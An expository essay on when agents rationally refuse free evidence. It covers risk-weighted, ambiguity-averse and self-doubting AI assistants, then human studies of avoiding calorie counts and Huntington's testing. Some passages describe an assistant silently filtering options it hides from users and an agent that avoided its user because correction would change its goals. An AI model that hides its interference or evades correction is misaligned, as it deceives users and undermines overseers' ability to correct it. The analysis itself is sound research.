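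If the assistant doesn't disclose what it hides, the user can't tell helpful interference from unhelpful interference. A list without the incompatible versions may look just like one with a competitor's products removed. The result about accurate beliefs doesn't help much, because it assumes that the user knows the assistant's policy or has accurate probabilities over the possible policies, and few people know this much about a real assistant.

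A well-meaning assistant can also be wrong about what the user wants. Suppose the user plans to replace their other software and needs a version that the assistant considers incompatible. If they saw the full list, they would choose that version, and the assistant would learn of its mistake. If the assistant has deleted that version from the list, the user can only choose from the rest, and the assistant may take their choice as confirmation that it was right.

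## An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes

The agents in the earlier sections maximise expected utility. An agent that uses a different rule to choose between risky options may turn down free evidence because of that rule alone.

Expected utility gives equal weight to equally likely outcomes, however good or bad they are. Many people are more cautious and pay special attention to the worst that could happen. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule that allows for this, risk-weighted expected utility. An agent that follows it has probabilities and utilities as usual, plus a risk function $r$ that turns probabilities into weights. If an act's possible outcomes have utilities $u_1\le u_2\le\dots\le u_n$ and probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the act is worth

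$$u_1+r(p_2+\dots+p_n)(u_2-u_1)+\dots+r(p_n)(u_n-u_{n-1}).$$

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting at least that much. If $r(p)=p$, this is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a cautious agent uses $r(p)=p^2$. For that agent, a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing is worth 25 instead of 50.

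### Turning down a free survey

Suppose an assistant is considering an action worth +1 if its user wants it and −1 if not, and the two cases are equally likely. Doing nothing is worth 0. The assistant can look at a free survey that is right about what the user wants 75% of the time.

| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, with $r(p)=p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Act without looking | 0 | −0.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
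| Act after a favourable survey | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Act after an unfavourable survey | −0.5 | −0.875 |
| Look, then do whatever is best | 0.25 | −0.094 |

Both agents would act after a favourable survey and do nothing after an unfavourable one. The expected-utility agent gains 0.25 by looking at the survey, but the cautious agent expects to lose 0.094, so it declines to look.

For the expected-utility agent, the value of looking is the average of its values after the two results, 0.5 and 0. Good's proof relies on this averaging. The same average for the cautious agent would be about +0.06, but that agent doesn't value looking by averaging. Before looking, it evaluates a plan with a 37.5% chance of +1, a 12.5% chance of −1 and a 50% chance of 0. Squaring reduces the weight on the gain from 37.5% to 14% and raises the weight on the loss from 12.5% to 23%. After a favourable survey, the chance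 of a gain is 75%, and squaring reduces its weight only to 56%, so acting is still worthwhile.

The cautious agent avoids the survey because it foresees its own later choice. Looking would be harmless if it could count on doing nothing afterwards, but it knows that a favourable result would lead it to act, and it currently considers that plan too risky. It avoids the survey even though its objective stays the same throughout.

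Whether the agent avoids the survey depends on how accurate it is. If the survey is right less than about 71% of the time, the agent would do nothing whatever the result, so it has no reason to avoid looking. If it is right more than about 82% of the time, the agent wants to look. The agent avoids only surveys between these two figures, which are accurate enough to change its choice but leave too high a risk of a bad outcome. Buchak explained this kind of avoidance in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). Evidence that might change what an agent does nearly always carries some risk of misleading it into a worse act. The possible gains always make up for this risk if the agent maximises expected utility, but they may not if it is cautious.

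Declining the survey is fairly safe in this example, because the agent then does nothing. But suppose the agent starts out 80% sure that its user wants the action. Acting at once is now worth 0.28 to the cautious agent. Looking at the survey first is worth only 0.2625, because an unfavourable result would make the agent stop, often mistakenly. The agent therefore acts without looking. An expected-utility agent would act whatever the survey showed, so it would have no reason to avoid looking. A rule that a designer chose for its caution can thus lead an agent to act without checking.

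### Why cautious rules share the problem

The trouble isn't specific to Buchak's formula. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, trace it to a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Their version has 100 equally likely tickets and four lotteries:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
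| Lottery B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Lottery C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Lottery D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A is safe, but prefer D to C, because neither is safe and D pays more. No expected-utility agent can have both preferences. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so they shouldn't affect either choice.

Suppose someone with these preferences can find out whether their ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, choosing between A and B is the same as choosing between C and D. They can't then keep both of their original preferences, so in one of the two choices they would switch to the lottery they now consider worse. Because they can foresee this, they would rather not find out before making that choice. This applies to any decision theory that permits the Allais preferences, provided the agent predicts its later choices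 and takes them as given.

If utility equals money, the agent that squares probabilities values A at $1,000 and B at about $990. After learning that its ticket is among the first eleven, it would value B at about $1,653 and take it. Finding out amounts to choosing B, which the agent values less than A beforehand, so it prefers not to know.

Making the agent value accurate beliefs for their own sake may not fix this. Buchak had suggested that avoiding evidence could be a sensible way to get what one wants but still a bad way to pursue the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue against this distinction. Evidence can make a belief less accurate, so an agent that is as cautious about inaccuracy as it is about other risks will sometimes avoid evidence even when accuracy is all it wants.

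### When evidence widens a range of probabilities

Some agents give a possibility a range of probabilities instead of a single number. An assistant that knows almost nothing about a user's tastes might use a range such as "between 20% and 90%", because any one number would be arbitrary. New evidence can widen such a range, an effect called dilation that Seidenfeld and Wasserman studied in 1993.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele illustrate this in *Can free evidence be bad?* with two urns of ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects one urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent may take a bet that gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

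The chance of black is exactly one half however the marbles are divided, so the bet is worth 1. Suppose the agent can first learn which urn the coin selected. That urn might contain anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, so the probability of black now ranges from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet from −1 to 3. This happens whichever urn the coin selected, so the agent knows beforehand that learning the result will widen the range of values.

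The agent's response depends on its rule for choosing. One cautious rule, gamma-maximin, judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the range. An agent with this rule would decline the bet after learning which urn it is, and get 0. If it doesn't learn this, it takes the bet, which is worth 1. It would therefore give up any amount of utility less than 1 to avoid free information about which urn it is.

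The same thing can happen with people's preferences. Suppose an assistant knows that exactly one of two flatmates likes curry but has no idea which, and each is equally likely to be home. Ordering curry is worth 3 if the person at home likes it and −1 if not. An assistant that uses gamma-maximin orders curry when it doesn't know who is home, and would rather not find out.

Gamma-maximin is one form of ambiguity aversion, a dislike of options whose probabilities are unknown. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern argue that an agent with a range of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information, even when it is relevant to what the agent is trying to predict.

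Bradley and Steele compare the agent to a committee with one member for each probability in its range. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another that they are all in the second. If each could then decide alone, each would like to know which urn the coin selected. But they decide together, and under gamma-maximin any member who thinks that betting is bad can block the bet. They all foresee this, so they all prefer not to know which urn was selected.

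A more permissive rule excludes an option only if some other option is better at every point in the range. After hearing which urn it is, the agent may either bet or decline, and it can't tell beforehand which it will do. Bradley and Steele prove that such an agent is sometimes allowed to pay to avoid free evidence but is never required to, and they prefer this rule for that reason. It is less reassuring to a designer, because the agent might still avoid evidence when the rule allows it.

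Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proposes that agents with ranges of probabilities can also value evidence by deferring to what their better-informed selves would think, and shows that rational agents of this kind do defer. But an agent can trust its informed self's opinions and still dislike how that self would bet, so this deference doesn't give the gamma-maximin agent a reason to look at the evidence.

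### Doubts about updating

Even an agent that maximises expected utility and has precise probabilities can sometimes do better by declining evidence. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* (2023) that this can happen when the agent isn't certain it will update correctly. Alice's answer in the hotel example might be misleading, but here the evidence is accurate and the risk is that the agent will draw the wrong conclusion from it.

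In Neth's simplest example, Ann knows that a coin is fair and can bet on its second toss, gaining $1 if she is right and losing $2 if she is wrong. She currently prefers not to bet. She can see the first toss before deciding, but thinks that with probability $\epsilon$ seeing it would make her commit the gambler's fallacy, so that after heads, for example, she would be convinced that tails was due. She would then make a bet that, by her present estimate, loses 50 cents on average. She therefore values seeing the toss at $-\epsilon/2$ and would rather not see it.

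The first toss is useless to Ann in that case, so Neth gives another in which it would help. The coin now has an unknown bias, and after seeing heads on the first toss, Ann should think that a second heads has probability 2/3. She can make a mild bet that gains or loses $1, or a drastic one that gains $2 or loses $10. If she updates correctly, she makes the mild bet, which is worth 1/3. If she overreacts and becomes more than 90% confident, she makes the drastic bet, which is worth −2 by the correct probability. Looking is therefore worth

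$$\tfrac13(1-\epsilon)-2\epsilon,$$

and Ann should decline to look if she thinks the chance of overreacting is above 1/7.

The threshold depends heavily on how much harm a mistaken agent could do. The expected-utility assistant with the free survey could only act or do nothing, so it would have reason to avoid looking at the result only if it thought it was more likely than not to read it backwards. An agent with more drastic options needs less self-doubt before it prefers not to look.

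Neth proves that any doubt about updating correctly justifies refusing evidence in some decision, assuming that the errors are unrelated to which act is in fact best. Suppose the correct probability after seeing some evidence is 70%, and the agent fears that it might arrive at 71%. Someone could offer it a bet that gains 0.295 or loses 0.705, which breaks even at 70.5%. The agent would decline the bet if it updated correctly and accept it if it made the error, so looking at the evidence could only hurt. But accepting loses only 0.005 on average, so a 1% chance of the error reduces the value of looking by just 0.00005. The theorem rules out a guarantee that the agent will always look, but it doesn't show that refusals will be common or important.

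An AI agent has good reasons for such doubts. Neth's paper on the off-switch game cites a 1990 result by Cooper that exact conditionalization is NP-hard for Bayesian networks, a standard way of representing probabilities. This makes it at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Dagum and Luby showed in 1993 that even approximating it is NP-hard. These results concern the hardest cases, and an agent may update accurately in many ordinary ones. But it would need to be certain that it will update accurately, and a physical system can also malfunction.

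Designers could try to restore Good's guarantee by making the agent certain that it updates correctly. Neth points out that a Bayesian who assigns zero probability to a possibility can never come to believe it. An agent built this way could read a report of a bug in its own updating and remain certain that it had none. That seems worse than occasionally refusing to look at evidence, especially in an agent that people are supposed to be able to correct.

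Neth uses the same idea to explain why someone might sensibly avoid a manipulative person who says only true things. The listener may expect to be swayed more by those truths than they should be. An assistant that suspected its user of trying to manipulate it would have a similar reason not to listen, but its suspicion might be wrong.

Neth briefly lists other limits of Good's theorem. Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980) and Maher (1990) discuss failures that arise when an agent's acts are correlated with the facts it is unsure about. These failures affect both evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world, and causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. Das (2023) discusses evidence that doesn't divide the possibilities into separate findings, as with Ahmed and Salow's clock.

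### Sticking to a plan

Both the squaring agent and the gamma-maximin agent refuse evidence because they treat their later choices as fixed, which is called sophisticated choice. Buchak contrasts it with naive choice, in which an agent follows the plan it likes best at each moment and ignores what it will want later, and resolute choice, in which it picks a plan and keeps to it.

To see the difference, suppose that the cautious assistant gets a small reward of 0.01 for looking at the 75% survey.

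| How it plans | What it does | Value, judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Looks, intending to do nothing, but acts if the survey is favourable | −0.084 |
| Sophisticated | Declines both the survey and the reward, and does nothing | 0 |
| Resolute | Looks, takes the reward and does nothing whatever the result | 0.01 |

Rachael Briggs uses a case like this as an objection to Buchak's rule. The sophisticated agent ends up with less than it could have had for certain by looking, taking the reward and then doing nothing. Buchak replies that this plan isn't open to a sophisticated agent, because it can't choose both steps at any single moment. On this view, its earlier and later selves are like two players in a game, each doing the best it can given what the other will do. Neither makes a mistake, even though the result is worse for both. Someone who thinks an agent can choose a whole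 plan at once has reason to favour resolute choice, which avoids the loss.

Resolute choice removes the reason to avoid evidence, since any plan that the agent could carry out without looking is also available after looking. But Campbell-Moore and Salow remark that it does so somewhat trivially. This matters for a value learner because the resolute assistant in the survey example looks at the survey and then ignores it. A designer who counted how often it consulted people would see an improvement, although its users' answers would have no more influence on what it did. If the survey were right 90% of the time, both the resolute assistant and the sophisticated one would follow the result.

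### Whether to build cautious agents

Many decision theorists see avoiding free evidence as a reason to reject the rules that lead to it. Wakker drew this conclusion in 1988 about rules that depart from expected utility in the way the Allais preferences do, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein made a similar objection to ambiguity aversion in 2009. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld wrote in 2008 that Bayesian decision theory with a single well-behaved prior was the only theory they knew of under which an agent never pays to avoid free data. Buchak also considers avoiding free evidence a serious drawback of risk-weighted utility.

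Neth replies that expected utility has the same consequence once we allow agents to doubt their own updating, so the objection is much weaker. The two cases aren't quite alike, because Ann declines evidence only since she might reason badly later, while the squaring agent declines it even if it is certain to reason perfectly by its own rule. Better engineering could therefore reduce Ann's problem but not the squaring agent's.

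If cautious decision rules make an agent avoid evidence, designers could choose not to use them. Neth considers this a reasonable response but thinks it has a significant drawback. Many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and may want an AI that acts for them to share that sensitivity. An agent may also have too little information to assign precise probabilities, so some researchers recommend using ranges of probabilities in AI. Others have considered ambiguity-averse rules for autonomous security systems. Neth also acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to any of these rules, so the argument is about agents that people might build, not about what current systems do.

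Designers can get some caution and keep Good's guarantee by changing the assistant's utilities without changing how it weighs probabilities. If they count an unwanted action as −2 instead of −1, an assistant that maximises expected utility will act only when it is more than two-thirds sure that the user wants the action. It still expects to gain 0.125 by looking at the 75% survey, and if it updates correctly, no free survey could make it expect to do worse. But this approach can't reproduce the Allais preferences. An assistant choosing for someone who prefers A to B and D to C would get one of those choices wrong, whatever utilities its designers set. For an assistant that learns what people want from their answers, this is probably a smaller problem than a standing reason not to ask.

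## A person who does not trust their later choices

The squaring agent turned down a free survey because it foresaw a later choice that it disliked in advance, although its objective never changed. People can have a similar reason to avoid evidence because their priorities do change. Someone planning next week's meals may want to skip dessert, and then want it when the menu arrives. Economists call such preferences time-inconsistent. Thunström, Nordström and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Self-Ignorance*, use a standard formula for them, which without ordinary discounting is

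$$U_t=u_t+\beta\,(u_{t+1}+u_{t+2}+\dots).$$

Here $u_t$ is the person's utility at time $t$, and $\beta$ is the weight they give to everything later. Suppose $\beta$ is one half. Today, the person gives half weight to both next week's dessert and the harm it will do next month, because both are in the future. Next week, they will count the dessert in full and the harm at half.

### Staying ignorant to stay disciplined

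*Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) shows why such a person might refuse information. In its model, someone can consume a good that causes an unknown amount of harm later. They can learn about the harm without effort or expense, but can't commit to any future choice.

Suppose a person will face an indulgence tomorrow that gives an immediate benefit of 1 and does later harm of 1.5 or 3.5, with equal probability. Tomorrow's self will count later harm at half its size. If it knows nothing more, it expects a harm of 2.5, counts this as 1.25, and abstains. It also abstains if it learns that the harm is 3.5, but if it learns that the harm is 1.5, it counts this as 0.75 and indulges.

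Today's self weighs the pleasure and the harm equally, so it sees that indulgence as a loss of 0.5. Finding out has a 50% chance of leading to it, so the value of information is −0.25 and today's self prefers not to find out.

Tomorrow's self indulges whenever the expected harm is below 2, but today's self approves only if it is below 1, so good news is dangerous when it leaves the expected harm between 1 and 2. Bad news can also be dangerous. In *Breakdown of Will and the Value of Information*, Kuehn and Wambach model people who have strategies for controlling their own inconsistency, and find that news of a serious illness might make those strategies collapse.

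Whether today's self wants the facts depends on what it already believes:

| Chance that the harm is only 1.5 | Value to today's self without the facts | Value with the facts | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 70% | 0 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| 80% | −0.9 | −0.4 | +0.5 |
| 90% | −0.7 | −0.45 | +0.25 |

Above 75%, tomorrow's self would indulge anyway, and only learning the facts could prevent that. So someone who starts at 80% might read a little about the harm, drop to 70%, and then have reason to stop reading. Carrillo and Mariotti find that, in general, each "incarnation" (the person at one moment) stops learning when its beliefs reach certain values.

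Tomorrow's self has less reason to stay ignorant. By its priorities, it gains 0.25 from indulging when the harm is mild, so looking is worth 0.125 to it. But if the temptation keeps returning, later selves will also know whatever it learns. By its priorities, it loses an average of 0.125 on each later occasion when they might lapse. If more than one such occasion lies ahead, it has reason not to look either, provided it expects its successors not to look. This only works if the temptation has no known end. A self facing a known last occasion would look, so the self before it would gain nothing by staying ignorant, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier self, back to the first.

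Carrillo and Mariotti show that when people do avoid information in this way, every incarnation of the person is better off than if they had all learned everything. But each incarnation still has to resist looking, and curiosity may make that difficult. *Information and Temptation* (2023) cites growing evidence that people often seek out information that could upset them or lead them into bad choices, even when it isn't directly relevant to a decision.

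### Where Good's proof breaks

Both selves in this example update correctly and maximise expected utility. The trouble is that they maximise different things. Let $u$ be the utility function of the self that decides whether to look, and $v$ that of the self that acts afterwards. After finding $E_k$, the later self takes the act $a_k$ that is best by $v$, so to the earlier self looking is worth

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\sum_i P(H_i\mid E_k)\,u(a_k,H_i).$$

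Good's proof requires $a_k$ to be at least as good as the original choice $a^*$ under $u$ after every finding. But the later self guarantees this only under $v$. The fourth assumption fails because the agent that learns and the agent that later chooses have different objectives.

*Dynamic (In)Consistency and the Value of Information* (Jakobsen, 2017) studies the general case. One decision maker ranks sources of information, knowing that a second, who may have different preferences or beliefs, will act on the information. The second could be another person or the same person later. The agent that avoided its user in the diamond-gathering grid had the same problem, since it foresaw that a correction would change what it pursued.

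Learning the facts would do no harm if an agent could commit now to its later choice. An agent that cannot commit may also act early to avoid leaving a decision to its later self. Brocas and Carrillo, in *A Theory of Haste with Applications to Construction of Nuclear Power Plants*, consider an irreversible project with an immediate, uncertain benefit and a delayed cost. Waiting has a positive value if it would reveal a lot, as it would for a consistent agent, but a negative value if it would reveal only a little. In the second case, the agent has a reason to go ahead at once.

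### Diners who decline the calorie count

The person in Carrillo and Mariotti's model stays ignorant to resist a temptation, while most experiments have looked at people who stay ignorant to give in to one. In Chicago Booth Review's *When Should You Choose to Be Ignorant?* (2026), the researcher Jane Risen contrasts Odysseus's crew, who plugged their ears against the Sirens, with diners who don't want to know how many calories are in a dessert because knowing might stop them from ordering it.

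Thunström and colleagues offered 148 people in Stockholm a choice between two ready meals, one with 900 calories and one with 490. Participants knew these numbers but not which meal had which. After they chose, 55 of them received the answer. The other 93 could take either a sheet with the answer or a blank one, and 54 of them (58%) took the blank one. Everyone could then switch meals before eating.

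Nordström, Thunström and colleagues (2020), in *Strategic ignorance of health risk*, ran a similar experiment with 201 adults in Copenhagen and added a group that received no information. Of the 96 people who could choose whether to receive the information, 44 (46%) declined it. The calorie figures in the table are for participants who had first picked the heavier meal, since they had the most reason to change their minds.

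| | Stockholm | Copenhagen |
|---|---|---|
| Share who declined the facts | 58% | 46% |
| Calories eaten by people who received the facts | 558 | 458 |
| Calories eaten by people who could decline them | 676 | 585 |
| Calories eaten by people who received none | No such group | 608 |

Because the researchers assigned people to these groups at random, the option to decline probably caused the extra eating. In Copenhagen, the difference between optional facts and no facts was small enough to be due to chance. The results also show that the facts would have changed what many of those who declined ate, so these people weren't simply indifferent.

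It is much less clear that time-inconsistent preferences explain this. A diner with a meal in front of them reads the calorie count and eats as the same self, so Good's theorem applies however little that self cares about the future. In Thunström and colleagues' model, accordingly, a present-biased diner declines the calorie count only if ignorance also reduces guilt. Their data support the link to present bias only weakly. They estimated $\beta$ from hypothetical choices between sums of money, found an average close to 1, and saw the predicted relationship only after dropping five outliers.

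Nordström and colleagues used real payments and a self-control questionnaire, and didn't find the link. People who declined the facts guessed that their meal had 550 calories on average, compared with 650 among people who had no chance to find out. They conclude that people stayed ignorant to keep believing the meal was low in calories. If so, the diners violate a different assumption of Good's theorem, that beliefs have no value of their own.

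### Protecting a decision already made

Kaitlin Woolley and Risen published a set of studies in 2018 that comes closer to a conflict between two objectives. In one, participants imagined being out with friends and wanting a chocolate cake. According to Nordström and colleagues, 63% declined to learn how many calories it had. Woolley writes for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that the researchers gave them a number anyway, and that people told 700 calories turned the cake down more often than people told 385, even among those who had wanted to avoid the number.

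In another study, participants faced a bet that paid only if a likeable student did badly in a class. They couldn't lose money on it, but most didn't want to profit from his misfortune. They could choose to learn the exact payout, which was between $0 and $25. Half could accept or refuse the bet, and the researchers automatically entered the other half. Participants who could refuse the bet were more likely to avoid learning the payout.

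This comparison is useful because both groups might dislike thinking about the money, but only one had a choice that the figure could change. Woolley and Risen conclude that people avoided the figure to protect an intuitive preference from a more deliberate one. They may instead have avoided it because refusing $25 feels worse than refusing an unknown amount. Even so, the design gives better evidence than the meals do that people were protecting a decision.

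People may hide this motive. Only 10 of the 53 Copenhagen participants who received the calorie facts said they would have declined them, whereas 46% declined when they had the option. *Hiding from the Truth* (Woolley and Risen, 2021) reports seven studies with 4,271 participants and five more with 3,013. More people avoided useful information when they had "cover", meaning that they could attribute the decision to something else. Chicago Booth illustrates the idea with an older experiment in which people chose between two rooms showing films, and a person in a wheelchair was in one of the rooms. When the rooms showed different films, people could avoid that person and attribute their choice to the film. Experiments that ask people outright whether they want a fact may therefore underestimate how often they avoid one.

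The habit seems to develop in childhood. *Becoming an Ostrich* (Santhanagopalan, Risen and Kinzler, 2025) reports three experiments with 320 American children aged 5 to 10. UChicago News' *Origins of the 'Ostrich Effect'* describes one scenario, in which the researchers offered children a video about why a sweet was bad for their teeth. Older children didn't want to see it if the sweet was their favourite, but were happy to if it was their least favourite. The youngest generally wanted all the information they could get, and began to avoid some of it only when the researchers told them the aim of the game was to be happy. This suggests that they could already predict how a fact would make them feel but didn't usually consider it.

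Woolley allows that the diner's mistake could be letting the calorie count spoil a rare treat, rather than avoiding the number. The same diner may order the cake without seeing the number and refuse it after seeing it, so an assistant that learns what people want from their choices has to decide which choice is better evidence.

### Evidence that changes what someone wants

In the indulgence example, the person's priorities change over time, whether or not they learn anything. Sometimes the evidence itself causes the change. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences that do this transformative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines them as experiences that both teach someone what something is like, which they couldn't have known otherwise, and alter their core preferences or goals.

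Paul (2015), in *Transformative Choice*, applies this to having a child. People often try to decide by imagining what parenthood would be like for them. Paul argues that they can't decide rationally on that basis, because they don't know what it is like and because becoming a parent often changes what they want. Paul says in *Transformative experiences* (2015), a discussion with the psychologist Paul Bloom, that the change comes from forming an attachment to a particular child, so babysitting or having nieces isn't enough to prepare someone for it. Paul limits the argument to the first child and is undecided about the second. If Paul is right, the decisive evidence arrives only after the choice. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they choose for the sake of finding out what parenthood is like.

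Pettigrew, in *Transformative experience and decision theory*, replies by reformulating decision theory to handle such cases. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite doesn't know how much they would enjoy it, but they can use other people's reports to assign probabilities to the possible answers. A value learner likewise assigns probabilities to its candidate objectives. This is a good answer for Vegemite, where the unknown is a taste the person may already have, but it is less complete for parenthood, because a prospective parent who knew exactly what they would come to want would still have to decide how much those future wants should count now.

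A made-up example separates the two problems. Suppose someone values a life without children at 10 and could first spend a month fostering a child. They think parenthood is equally likely to be worth 4 or 12 to them, and the month would reveal which. They would stay childless without the month, but after it they would choose parenthood if it was worth 12. This raises their expected value from 10 to 11, so the month is worth 1, consistent with Good's theorem.

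Now suppose that parenthood is worth 4 by their present preferences, but the month would create an attachment that made them value it at 12. They would then choose to become a parent, losing 6 by their present preferences and gaining 2 by their later ones. In both cases, an observer might see a hesitant person spend a month with a child and then decide to have one.

In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) ask whether a rational choice should depend only on the preferences someone has beforehand. If so, the person in the second case has good reason to turn down the month. If the later preferences also count, and both sets of numbers are on a common scale, the month is worthwhile only if the later preferences get more than three quarters of the weight.

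## People at risk of Huntington's disease who do not take the test

The Copenhagen diners may have declined the calorie count so they could keep believing their meal was light. People at risk of Huntington's disease may avoid the test for a similar reason, with much more at stake. Huntington's is an inherited brain disorder that causes involuntary movements, psychiatric problems and gradual loss of mental ability. There is no cure. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. Anyone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the gene variant that causes the disease.

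Since 1993, a blood test has been able to predict with near certainty whether a person will develop Huntington's disease. The laboratory charges $200 to $300, and counselling may double the cost. Few people at risk take the test, even though the result matters for decisions about children, saving, education and retirement. If people cared only about outcomes, most of those at risk would have good reason to take it.

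### What untested people believe and do

*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses data from a study that followed 1,001 people at about 40 clinics in the United States and Canada between 1999 and 2010. All of them knew they were at risk, and none had taken the test when they joined. About every nine months, an examiner checked their movements and rated the signs of Huntington's from 0 (normal) to 4 (at least 99% confident of the disease). The participants didn't see these ratings. They gave their own estimate, from 0 to 100, of the chance that they carried the variant, and most also reported on major life events several times.

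Over the ten years, about 7% of participants took the test, and only about 5% did so before showing any signs of the disease. The study might have attracted unusually reluctant people, since it admitted only those who had not been tested, but testing rates among at-risk people in general were similar.

People were more likely to take the test as signs of the disease appeared. According to a 2011 draft of *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, the testing rate was 1.5% among people with no motor signs and 4.6% among those with the most. Someone who reaches their late fifties without symptoms has only about a 4% chance of carrying the variant, so the test would probably bring good news, but such people were no more likely to take it.

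Participants' own estimates of their chance of carrying the variant rose only slightly with signs of the disease. They averaged about 40% among people with few signs and just over 50% among people who almost certainly had the disease. Among untested people whom examiners rated 4, 11% said there was no chance that they carried the variant.

Their plans reflected the signs even less. People who knew they carried the variant were more likely than people who knew they didn't to retire, divorce, have a pregnancy (their own or a partner's), make a major financial change or change their recreation. The difference in the likelihood of each change in a given year averaged 10 percentage points. Among untested people with more than a 90% chance of carrying the variant, the average difference was only 2 points, which could be due to chance. They did retire somewhat more often than people who knew they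 didn't carry it, but less often than people who knew they did.

The price of the test explains little of this. In the study, 60% of people who hadn't taken it said that preferring to live with uncertainty was an important reason, compared with 20% who cited money and 8% who cited time. At-risk Canadians have less reason to worry about losing insurance, but only about 7% of them took the test before symptoms appeared, compared with 5% of Americans.

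### Hope as something to protect

Oster and colleagues explain these findings with a model from *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005). In this model, people enjoy good things in advance, so a hopeful belief makes them happier now. But they also act on the belief, and their decisions get worse as it moves away from the truth. Optimal expectations are the beliefs that give a person the highest average well-being over time, given both effects. Some optimism usually raises well-being, because a slightly overoptimistic belief adds noticeably to the pleasure of looking forward and hardly affects decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that people form these beliefs through an automatic process they are unaware of.

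A small calculation shows when refusing the test is best. Suppose that, with the right plans, a healthy life is worth 1 and a life with the disease is worth 0, and that planning for the wrong future lowers either value by 0.6. A person at 50% risk also cares about what they expect, and gives this a weight $\delta$ relative to what eventually happens.

| | What they expect | What happens, on average | Total if $\delta=0.4$ | Total if $\delta=0.8$ |
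|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the test | 0.5 on average | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Decline, and believe they are healthy | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Decline, and believe the risk is 50% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The person who gives anticipation a weight of 0.8 does best by declining the test and believing they are healthy. The test would help them plan better, but they could no longer believe what they like. Because declining is reasonable by their own standards, Oster and colleagues warn against inadvertently telling people their genetic status.

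As long as an untested person would plan for a healthy life, the value of the test is

$$p(\Omega-\delta)-C,$$

where $p$ is the true risk, $\Omega$ is the loss from planning for health and then falling ill, and $C$ is the burden of taking the test. If $\delta$ is greater than $\Omega$, the person refuses even a free test. If it is smaller, the test becomes more valuable as the risk rises. With $\Omega=0.6$ and $\delta=0.4$, it is worth 0.1 before any burden to someone at 50% risk, but only 0.04 to someone at 20%, so a burden of 0.05 would deter only the second.

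A model without anticipation can also produce optimistic plans, but only if one planning error is much worse than the other. For someone at 90% risk to plan for health, wrongly planning for illness would have to be at least nine times as bad as wrongly planning for health. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather have children too early or too late, and whether they would rather retire too early or too late. Opinion split fairly evenly, which gives no support to such a large difference, although they did not ask how strongly people preferred one error to the other.

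The 2011 draft also fitted the model to the data and estimated that a completely free test would raise the testing rate to only about 9%. This estimate is sensitive to the weight on anticipation. In the same simulation, reducing that weight from 0.97 to 0.9 raised the rate from 2% to 55%.

### Dread without false hope

The person in the last row of the table cares about anticipation but has accurate beliefs, and would gain from the test at either weight. Someone with accurate beliefs can't expect a test to make the future look worse on average, so caring about one's expectations isn't enough to make ignorance attractive. The people in Brunnermeier and Parker's model avoid the test because they can hold a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

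In Andrew Caplin and John Leahy's 2001 model of anticipation, utility depends on psychological states such as anxiety, which depend on what a person thinks may happen. The model doesn't require false beliefs, and Kőszegi (2003), in *Health anxiety and patient behavior*, applies it to patients who interpret evidence correctly. A patient's utility is $u(x)$, where $x$ is the health they expect given what they know. If $u$ is concave, meaning that it flattens as $x$ rises, bad news lowers utility more than equally good news raises it.

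Suppose $u(x)=\sqrt{x}$ and planning for the wrong future loses only 0.2. At 50% risk, an untested patient expects 0.4, which gives a utility of $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$. Testing gives a utility of 1 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.5, so the patient declines the test. If wrong plans lose 0.6, as before, the untested patient expects only 0.2 and gets a utility of 0.45, so the test is worth taking.

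Both models can explain refusal, but they make different predictions about the people who refuse. Kőszegi's patient knows the risk is 50% and plans accordingly, while Brunnermeier and Parker's patient believes they will not get the disease. The two patients may also want different tests. Under some conditions, Kőszegi's patient goes either to the best doctor available or to none. Oster and colleagues suggest that a less accurate test might attract more people because it would leave some hope.

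Kőszegi's model also predicts that patients will avoid serious news but not minor news, and will never avoid a diagnosis if every possible result is fully treatable. An experiment described in a review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017), *Information Avoidance*, fits the first prediction. Participants could have their blood tested for two herpes viruses. To avoid learning their result, 5% gave up $10 when the test was for the milder virus, and 16% did when it was for the one they considered more serious. This is clearer evidence of avoidance than the Huntington figures, because these people paid not to know. Golman and colleagues call avoidance "active" only when people know that information is available and would decline it even if it were free.

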